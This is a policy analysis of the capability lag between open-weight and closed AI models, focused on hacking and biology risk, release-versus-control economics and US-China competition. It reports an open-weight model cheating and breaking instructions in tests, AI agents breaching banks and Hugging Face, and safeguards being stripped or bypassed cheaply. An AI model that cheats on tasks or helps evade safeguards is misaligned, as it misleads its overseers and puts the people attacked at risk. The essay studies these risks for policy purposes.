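Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release a comparable model to the public until Fable 5 in June. Measuring from April makes the lag about two months longer.

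### The lag in hacking

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks need some technical background, and the hardest need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

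AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older, so AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months. In 2025 it had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

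GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the strongest closed models in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. They published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before it was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far models could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, above GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached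 that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because hosting constraints limited which tests they could run, and they didn't convert the results into a lag in months.

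Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own figures, in which the model found flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 (84.5 percent against 83.8) but was much worse at exploiting them (54.4 percent against 78.0). In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

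Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to do this, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so an open-weight model acquired one of the most worrying abilities of 2026 about four months later. The two models may not succeed equally often. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures give the finding some support.

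Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a slightly longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The group's October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), counts the gap back from that month. By that count, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of March or April, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's comparison.

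### Why the estimates differ

The lag varies with the task, even for a single model. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, and in hacking to one from February 2026, which makes the lag about six months overall and four in hacking. Kimi K3 lagged more in hacking than in general ability. Its general score was 95 days behind when its weights came out, according to Raschka, but it failed at the hardest part of building exploits.

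Hacking combines several skills, and open-weight models seem to have caught up faster at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. None of these figures measures how much models help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

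The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests and models. Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks, gave an average lag of three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months. But CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. Epoch AI averaged over the best open-weight models of the period, while CAISI ran its own tests on one model.

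A model's score also depends on how much computing the tester lets it use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The closed model GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. When the testers reran its failures with a bigger computing budget, that task length rose to 10.5 hours.

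AISI allowed each model the same amount of text when it compared them on its network, but that comparison doesn't account for price. One attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, which might make up for some of its weakness.

Test scores may not reflect how models perform in real use. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though the leading models did better. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to get some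 of its answers. A right answer reached by cheating doesn't show that a model can do the work. AISI's simulated networks are also easier to attack than well-protected real ones, because nobody is defending them.

Other evidence suggests that the scores reflect real ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on real browser software. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still choosing GLM-5.2 for ordinary work weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to use. People may adopt an open-weight model before it equals the best closed one.

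Some widely repeated figures for how far open models trail closed ones are simply asserted. One is the three-month gap in Mahmood's May 2026 paper for the America First Policy Institute, though it matches Epoch AI's figure from October 2025.

David Sacks estimated an American lead of six to nine months. A few weeks later he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic's two best models were offline when GLM-5.2 came out, so his comparison may have excluded them.

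| Source | Date | Ability | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months | Measured |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Measured |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months | Measured |
| Mahmood | May 2026 | General | 3 months | Asserted |
| Sacks, in The Next Web | By July 2026 | General | Almost none | Asserted |
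| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | Measured |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Measured |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days | Measured |

### What a six-month lag means

Suppose the best closed model succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and that this task length doubles every three months. An open model six months behind is two doublings behind, so it has the same success rate only on four-hour tasks. Six months later it reaches 16 hours, but by then the closed model has reached 64. The closed model's task length is always 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times the open model's.

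A bank with early access to the closed model would have six months to fix the flaws that a 16-hour model can exploit. That is plenty of time for a company that updates its software every week, but very little for a water utility that rarely updates its software.

The capability gap depends on both the lag and the doubling time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could handle had doubled about every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. It also found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

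When progress speeds up, the lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability grows. If ability doubles every six months, a six-month lag is a twofold difference. If it doubles every three months and the lag falls to four, the difference rises to about 2.5 times. The shorter lag AISI found in 2026 therefore means defenders have less time, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models are catching up to closed ones in ability.

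### What sets the lag

Computing power is the most obvious influence on the gap. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese companies still publish the strongest open-weight models, which trail closed models by no more than a few months despite the shortage of chips.

Better training methods help open models keep up. The MIRI draft assumes that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who knows the newer methods can match a six-month-old model with about 58 percent of the computing used to train it. Developers can also improve a model without starting again. Xu reported in *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that its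 gains came from much more training at the later stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

The lag also depends on which companies choose to release their models' weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could end it immediately by releasing the weights of its best model. If Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs, the overall lag would eventually become that of the best American open-weight model, which Raschka estimates at about six months instead of three.

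Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay. After the safety work, simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues.

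### Did Moonshot copy an Anthropic model?

Distillation may shorten the lag further, because a follower doesn't have to work out the leading developer's methods. In June, researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, and China denied it.

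The test results give the accusation some indirect support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building exploits. The public versions of American models have safeguards against this, so a developer copying their answers would collect many good examples of ordinary programming and few complete exploits. But a developer that hadn't trained its model to build exploits would get the same result.

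The release dates weaken the charge if the copied model was Fable 5. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and the June export order had kept Fable 5 offline for about half of that time. That gave Moonshot less than three weeks of public access in which to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Most of Kimi K3's ability is very unlikely to have come from Fable 5, though Moonshot could have used some answers in a last round of training.

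The dates don't rule out copying from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's general score by late April, before Fable 5 existed, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed Fable 5 to match it. Anthropic's records of who used its models, together with Moonshot's training data, could probably show whether Moonshot copied from Claude.

Even if the charge is true, stopping distillation might lengthen the lag only a little. Few organisations had access to Mythos Preview, which should have made it hard to copy, but GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about four months later.

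### If AI does most of the research

The lag could grow once AI does most AI research. The company with the best model could run many copies of it on its own chips and use their discoveries to build a better model, which would then do better research. A company with fewer chips could run fewer copies and fewer experiments. The leader might also stop selling its strongest model, so competitors could no longer train their own models on its answers. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that this feedback loop has begun.

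The argument that the lag would shrink is that followers can also use AI to do research. Anyone can use a published model to help build its successor without asking permission or paying its developer. According to Interconnects, some people working on frontier AI systems used GLM-5.2. If the leader hits problems that more research can't quickly solve, or slows down for safety, followers could close the gap. They also know from the leader's results that a new ability is possible, which saves them some failed attempts.

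The lag seems more likely to grow while the leading American companies have far more chips, because AI systems that do research need computing power both to reason and to run experiments. It seems less likely to grow if methods spread quickly or new discoveries greatly reduce the computing power needed. Even if the lag stayed the same, the difference in ability would be much larger. If the task length in the earlier example doubled every month, a model six months behind could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long.

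The published lag might not show a growing gap, because it compares only models that people outside the companies can test. If the leading company kept its strongest models for its own research, open-weight models could appear to be catching up while falling further behind. The government would have to see the private models to know how much warning it had before open-weight models matched them.

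## Whether open release helps attackers more than defenders

Defenders have to use a few months' warning for it to protect people. Publishing a model is a mistake only if the harm from helping attackers outweighs the benefits to everyone else. Criminals and security teams already use open-weight models for hacking, so researchers can examine real cases. Biological attacks are so rare that the evidence on biology comes from tests and trials.

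### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September 2026 an attacker using AI agents began breaking into South Korean banks and finance companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) called this the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. On 6 October the count was seven firms and at least 68,000 people. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) put it at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records by 14 October. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits.

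*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, identified servers behind a hacking campaign against South Korean finance. ARTEX is a Chinese tool that tests a network's security by attacking it automatically. It has no model of its own, so it connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with two other companies' models: GLM-5.3, which has open weights, and Grok 4.6, which is closed. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the attacker also used Claude itself, though it may have meant Claude Code.

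In their November report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China called the breaches "an early warning". The breaches show that a criminal can put Chinese models to serious use, but it is less clear that publishing the weights helped the attacker. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting. Published weights helped if the reseller ran its own copy, but if it only passed requests on to DeepSeek's servers, a closed model sold in the same way would have worked just as well. The attacker also used a closed model for part of the work.

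Attackers' skill matters too, because a model that helps beginners creates new attackers as well as speeding up existing ones. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made hacking easy even for people without special skills. The attacker asked an AI model where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, which an experienced criminal would probably have known. But the attacker also asked for help writing a security researcher's résumé, so they may have had training but no criminal contacts. The résumé's details were inconsistent, and nobody had confirmed them.

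Weak defences clearly contributed. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October. Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission, told parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". He was considering loosening the network separation rules, which limit how far banks can use outside AI services to look for their own flaws but did not constrain the attacker.

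ARTEX's developer responded to the bank hack by making the tool closed-source and promising no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This could not remove the copies people already had. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a spying operation that had combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The operation may have started before the tool was withdrawn, but it shows that spies had used ARTEX as well as a lone bank hacker.

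Neither campaign clearly involved an attacker running downloaded weights on private hardware, where no company could notice or cut off the attacker. The South Korean security firm Genians has found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used and experimented with locally run models. This is worrying because a state group needs no reseller, but signs of experimentation are much weaker evidence than a successful attack would be.

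### What each side takes from Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender. According to the company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruding agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and work out what the intruders had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days.

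Closed models had refused to do that job. Fortune (2026) noted that the choice of a Chinese replacement, GLM-5.2, drew the most attention. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Supporters of open release can point out that closed models failed the victim and that the attacker was itself a closed model. In its August investigation, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Supporters of restriction can answer that the incident showed what a capable model does without its safeguards, and that anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model.

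Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that other organisations should have a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an attack. It said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Defenders could get access to such capabilities without everyone else getting it too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper by Daniel Commey, suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has checked, or a private copy of a model that its developer never publishes. Both would suit a large bank, but a small firm that had never expected to need one would probably have neither.

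Two cases, Hugging Face and the Korean banks, can't establish how often open release helps attackers compared with defenders, and the cases that become public are a poor sample. If a security team uses an open-weight model to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no breach to report. Attackers also hide which models they used.

There are general reasons to expect attackers to do better, at least at first. An attacker needs only one way into a system, while a defender has to guard all of them. Zhang adds that AI tools still make mistakes, so defenders hesitate to trust them in their most important systems. An attacker can usually just try again when a model gets something wrong. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that leaned towards attackers in the short term.

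### Biology: tests of models and tests of people

In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case for gpt-oss before publishing the weights. Its researchers trained the model further, as someone with bad intentions might, and tested the result. The larger gpt-oss model was roughly level with existing Chinese open models on practical laboratory knowledge, and the best models in the comparison were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities but still published the weights.

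The decision was defensible in terms of added risk, because the Chinese models were already available. But the test measured a model's knowledge, and making a pathogen also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

Two studies of beginners show how much that difference can matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people computer-based biology problems, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put 153 beginners in a laboratory and randomly gave some of them AI models. About 5 percent of the AI group finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but both differences could have been due to chance.

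In mid-2025, AI made beginners much better at answering biology questions but not measurably better at completing laboratory work. That is fairly reassuring about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about today's models, because open-weight models have since passed the best closed models of mid-2025 in general ability.

Developers are also finding it harder to rule out the danger. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The same month, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict the model later, so it has to judge the danger correctly before release.

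### How well safeguards last

Safeguards in published models have not stopped anyone who seriously wants to remove them. Earlier research estimated that removing a model's safety training costs a few hundred dollars, and the House committees estimate that it would take a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3. Criminal gangs and governments can easily afford either amount.

Safeguards may still be worth having, because many people who might misuse a model won't bother to remove them. Commey considers them worthwhile if the casual misuse they prevent, plus any permanent harm they avert, outweighs the work they obstruct for legitimate users and any other benefits lost. His example assumes that safeguards stop 62 percent of casual misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13 percent. On those assumptions, a release with safeguards is much better than one without.

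The 62 percent figure may be too high, because once one person removes a model's safeguards and posts the altered copy, everyone else can skip that step. How much the safeguards deter casual users then depends on how easily those users can find an altered copy and whether they trust it. Commey has no measurements of either.

### Who gets a substitute first

Commey's model is useful mainly because it separates questions that arguments about openness tend to treat as one. It starts with a developer that has a powerful AI system and could withhold it. Others can still get an equivalent through theft, distillation, a foreign release or their own research. Withholding the system therefore delays each group only until it finds a substitute, which some groups do sooner than others.

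He divides users into sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals; defenders scattered across many organisations; and opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go looking for one. Each group's chance of finding a substitute is the same every week and is expressed as a yearly rate. The average wait in years is one divided by that rate.

The chance that a group still has no substitute for the model after a given number of years is e^(−rate × years). For attackers with a rate of 0.95, the chance after one year is e^(−0.95), or about 0.39. If having the model is worth one unit of capability, releasing it raises attackers' expected capability at that point by about 0.39 units.

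| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Expected gain from release, one year on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated attackers do because they were less likely to have found a substitute. This is the strongest version of the claim that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. Commey also counts the total time each group has the model, giving less weight to later years. On that measure, withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do. With his numbers, the advantage is worth only about two months.

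But opportunists gain by far the most, so whether release does more good than harm depends on how many of them there are and how much damage each could do. The substitute rates don't measure either of these.

Commey made up the rates to illustrate the argument, and changing them can reverse which side gains more. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 of a unit to attackers and 0.22 to defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. With the rates in the table, a model about 28 percent more useful for attack than for defence would give sophisticated attackers the larger gain after a year.

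A bigger problem with applying Commey's model to the present is its assumption that each group finds its substitute independently. In practice, the most likely substitute for a withheld American model is a Chinese open-weight model, which everyone can download on the same day. If the Chinese model arrives six months after the American one would have been released, then after a year, releasing the American model would have added very little to anyone's abilities, including those of opportunists. Withholding it would have kept such a model from opportunists for six months, but also from most defenders. Some spy agencies might have had private access to the American model all along.

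Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which rules out most opportunistic attackers and many small hospitals unless they rent the chips.

### When release beats control

Commey then adds up the benefits and harms. Suppose H is the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Suppose L is the net loss from releasing it if they could never have found a substitute. L includes H, the opportunists' misuse and any irreversible harm, minus the benefits of release. In the simplest version of the model, release becomes better than keeping control once the attackers' rate is above

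discount rate × (L ÷ H) ÷ (1 − L ÷ H).

Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35, which sets how much less a harm counts for each year it is delayed. If L is half of H, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute within about three years on average. If L is 80 percent of H, they would have to find one in under nine months on average for release to be better. At the attackers' rate of 0.95 a year, release is better if L is below about 73 percent of H.

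There may be no threshold. If the benefits of release are smaller than the opportunists' misuse plus the irreversible harm, then L is larger than H, and control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. This seriously weakens the argument that others will publish anyway, at least when "others" means only foreign governments. China having its own model doesn't settle whether to release one that thousands of petty criminals could use. The argument is much stronger when the foreign substitute is itself public.

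A fuller version compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. With Commey's starting numbers, giving defenders about 20 months of early access does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and permanent control does noticeably worse than both.

He also tried 2,048 other combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was the best choice in 44 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These percentages should not be read as odds, because they depend on how widely he let the inputs vary. Permanent control was best in 32 percent of cases when he widened the ranges and in 8 percent when he narrowed them. Releasing a powerful model with almost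 no safeguards still seems to be rarely the best choice, though this partly reflects his assumption that it causes at least as much irreversible harm as the other options.

### Did Project Glasswing pass the test?

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Getting the model early isn't enough. If defenders complete their protection at rate d and attackers find substitutes at rate a, the chance of success in a window of t years is

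d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t)).

Commey's starting value for d is 2.5, which means defenders need just under five months on average. With attackers at 0.95, a one-month window succeeds about 18 percent of the time, a one-year window about 70 percent, and an endless window only about 72 percent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, even an endless window succeeds only about 11 percent of the time. Past a certain point, spending money on installing fixes faster does more good than lengthening the window.

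Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, is the obvious test case, though an inexact one because Anthropic never published the model's weights. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, about two months later, but it ran on Anthropic's servers with safeguards. The defenders' head start over attackers therefore more plausibly ended when GLM-5.3's weights were released, around the end of August. The House committees put the gap at five months.

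If the window lasted four and a half months and the partners needed just under five months on average, they would have finished about 61 percent of their protective work in time. If the window closed earlier, with Fable 5, they would have finished about 34 percent. Organisations that take two years on average to install fixes would have finished 17 percent, even with the longer window.

These are only illustrations, because outsiders don't know how fast the partners actually work. According to Commey, nobody has yet measured the time between getting a model and having tested protection in place. Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for software flaws launched in July, had reported that it was receiving and ranking flaws, but not how quickly anyone was fixing them.

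The attackers' side is uncertain too. Security firms reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older open models within weeks, so the window for finding flaws may have been very short. The window for building complete attacks was probably closer to the full four or five months. A government might also have secretly had a capable model of its own.

Glasswing's benefits extended beyond its members, though, because when a company that makes a browser or an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected. Based on what is public, the programme probably helped people with up-to-date software a fair amount and did very little for the sort of organisation that Korean regulators found deficient in the basics. My guess would be wrong if partners held back their findings.

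### What changes when the model is superhuman

The results of Commey's model depend most on irreversible loss, which is the chance of a permanent catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. The model takes this value as an input rather than predicting it. Commey's starting value for release with safeguards is 0.38, on a scale where the best and worst policies differ by about 0.9. If that value roughly doubled, permanent control would beat immediate release, and if it roughly tripled, control would also beat the defender-first window.

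A superhuman model could easily push it further than that. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm adds 10 units of expected harm, far more than any other number in the calculation. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would add only 0.001 and could ignore it. Most of the disagreement between Huang and Amodei is about this probability, which no experiment on current models can determine.

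A superhuman model would also have fewer substitutes. The first one would have no equal, so publishing it would give everyone with the hardware to run it, including attackers who can normally find alternatives, capabilities that they mostly could not get elsewhere.

A superhuman model might help defenders work faster, perhaps by writing and testing a software fix in minutes. But hospitals would still have to install the fix, and factories would still have to make and distribute a vaccine. An attacker with a new virus doesn't have to wait for either. This is a reason to give defenders a long head start, probably longer in biology than in software.

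Commey's three groups are all people, so comparing attackers' gains with defenders' gains leaves out the danger that most worries supporters of a halt. If nobody can control a superhuman model, a published copy could cause a disaster without any attacker, perhaps while a well-meaning defender was running it.

Keeping the model closed could also cause permanent losses. Commey sets these losses at zero in his starting numbers, but he mentions theft from the developer and political capture. In his wider trials, control came out better about half as often when these losses were high as when they were low. For a superhuman model, political capture could mean a company or government that nobody can ever remove. The choice would then depend mainly on which permanent loss is more likely and worse, and hardly at all on how quickly attackers find substitutes.

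## Whether American open models strengthen the US or China

An American open-weight model can help both the United States and China. Foreign governments and companies may build on it instead of a Chinese one, which brings American firms customers and influence. But Chinese laboratories and the Chinese army can download it too. Which country gains more depends largely on what each would have used otherwise, and by late 2026 most of the best free alternatives were Chinese.

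### What a free model earns its supplier

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, a larger share than American models, according to Just Security. Developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads are a rough guide to influence, because a company can download a model many times and never build anything with it. But Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

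A developer earns nothing when someone downloads its weights, but it gains later if users pay it to host the model, buy its other products, or design their software around its next version. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a further gain for China. Cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, delivery networks and robots, where their use produces real-world data that can improve later models. American companies might find that data hard to match even if their models score better on tests. This probably works best inside China, because a factory in Brazil that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't have to send Alibaba any data.

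Many countries want AI that no foreign government can take away. Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment discussed this at a workshop on 17 June, five days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. They write in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, published by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, that the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch". They expect that a "good enough" model will do for many purposes, and that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with systems of their own, often built on modified open models.

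American open weights would suit these countries well. Washington could instead promise them access to closed models, but the researchers note that many governments don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. A downloaded model requires much less trust, though it gives Washington less leverage.

### *Beijing's AI Playbook*

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. They had started the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They collected documents, written answers and internal test records from the companies, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, businesses and academics. The three companies are not a representative sample, so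 they show how American firms use Chinese models but not how many do.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb says its AI work still "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

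DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved 25 Chinese model families for uses that cost at least $5,000 each in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer.

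Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model.

The committees reached five findings:

- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track, since nobody needs a contract to download weights.
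- Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the most recent independent ranking the committees checked, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models. American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, worth about $500 million a year by a Forbes estimate that the committees did not confirm.
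- Beijing uses open release deliberately to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. State funds and subsidised computing help the developers survive heavy losses.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. The committees estimate that $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

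Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives many of these figures. The first two findings are well supported, because the companies' own records show what they use and why. Part of the fourth is also well documented. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But the existence of a plan to create dependence doesn't prove that the plan works, and DoorDash's answers suggest that most of its dependence is shallow.

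In 12 recommendations, the committees urge the government to help build American alternatives, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit distillation, and agree on lasting rules with allies. Federal agencies and contractors would stop using Chinese models, with a narrow waiver process. Operators of high-risk parts of critical infrastructure would also stop using them. The government would test Chinese models systematically, and sellers would provide an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and where they came from.

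The first group matters most for American release policy. The two chairmen are among the strongest critics of China in Congress and want a national effort to build models that companies can download and adapt. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the report shows the risk of not competing seriously in the market for cheap open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

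### Is it Huawei again?

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

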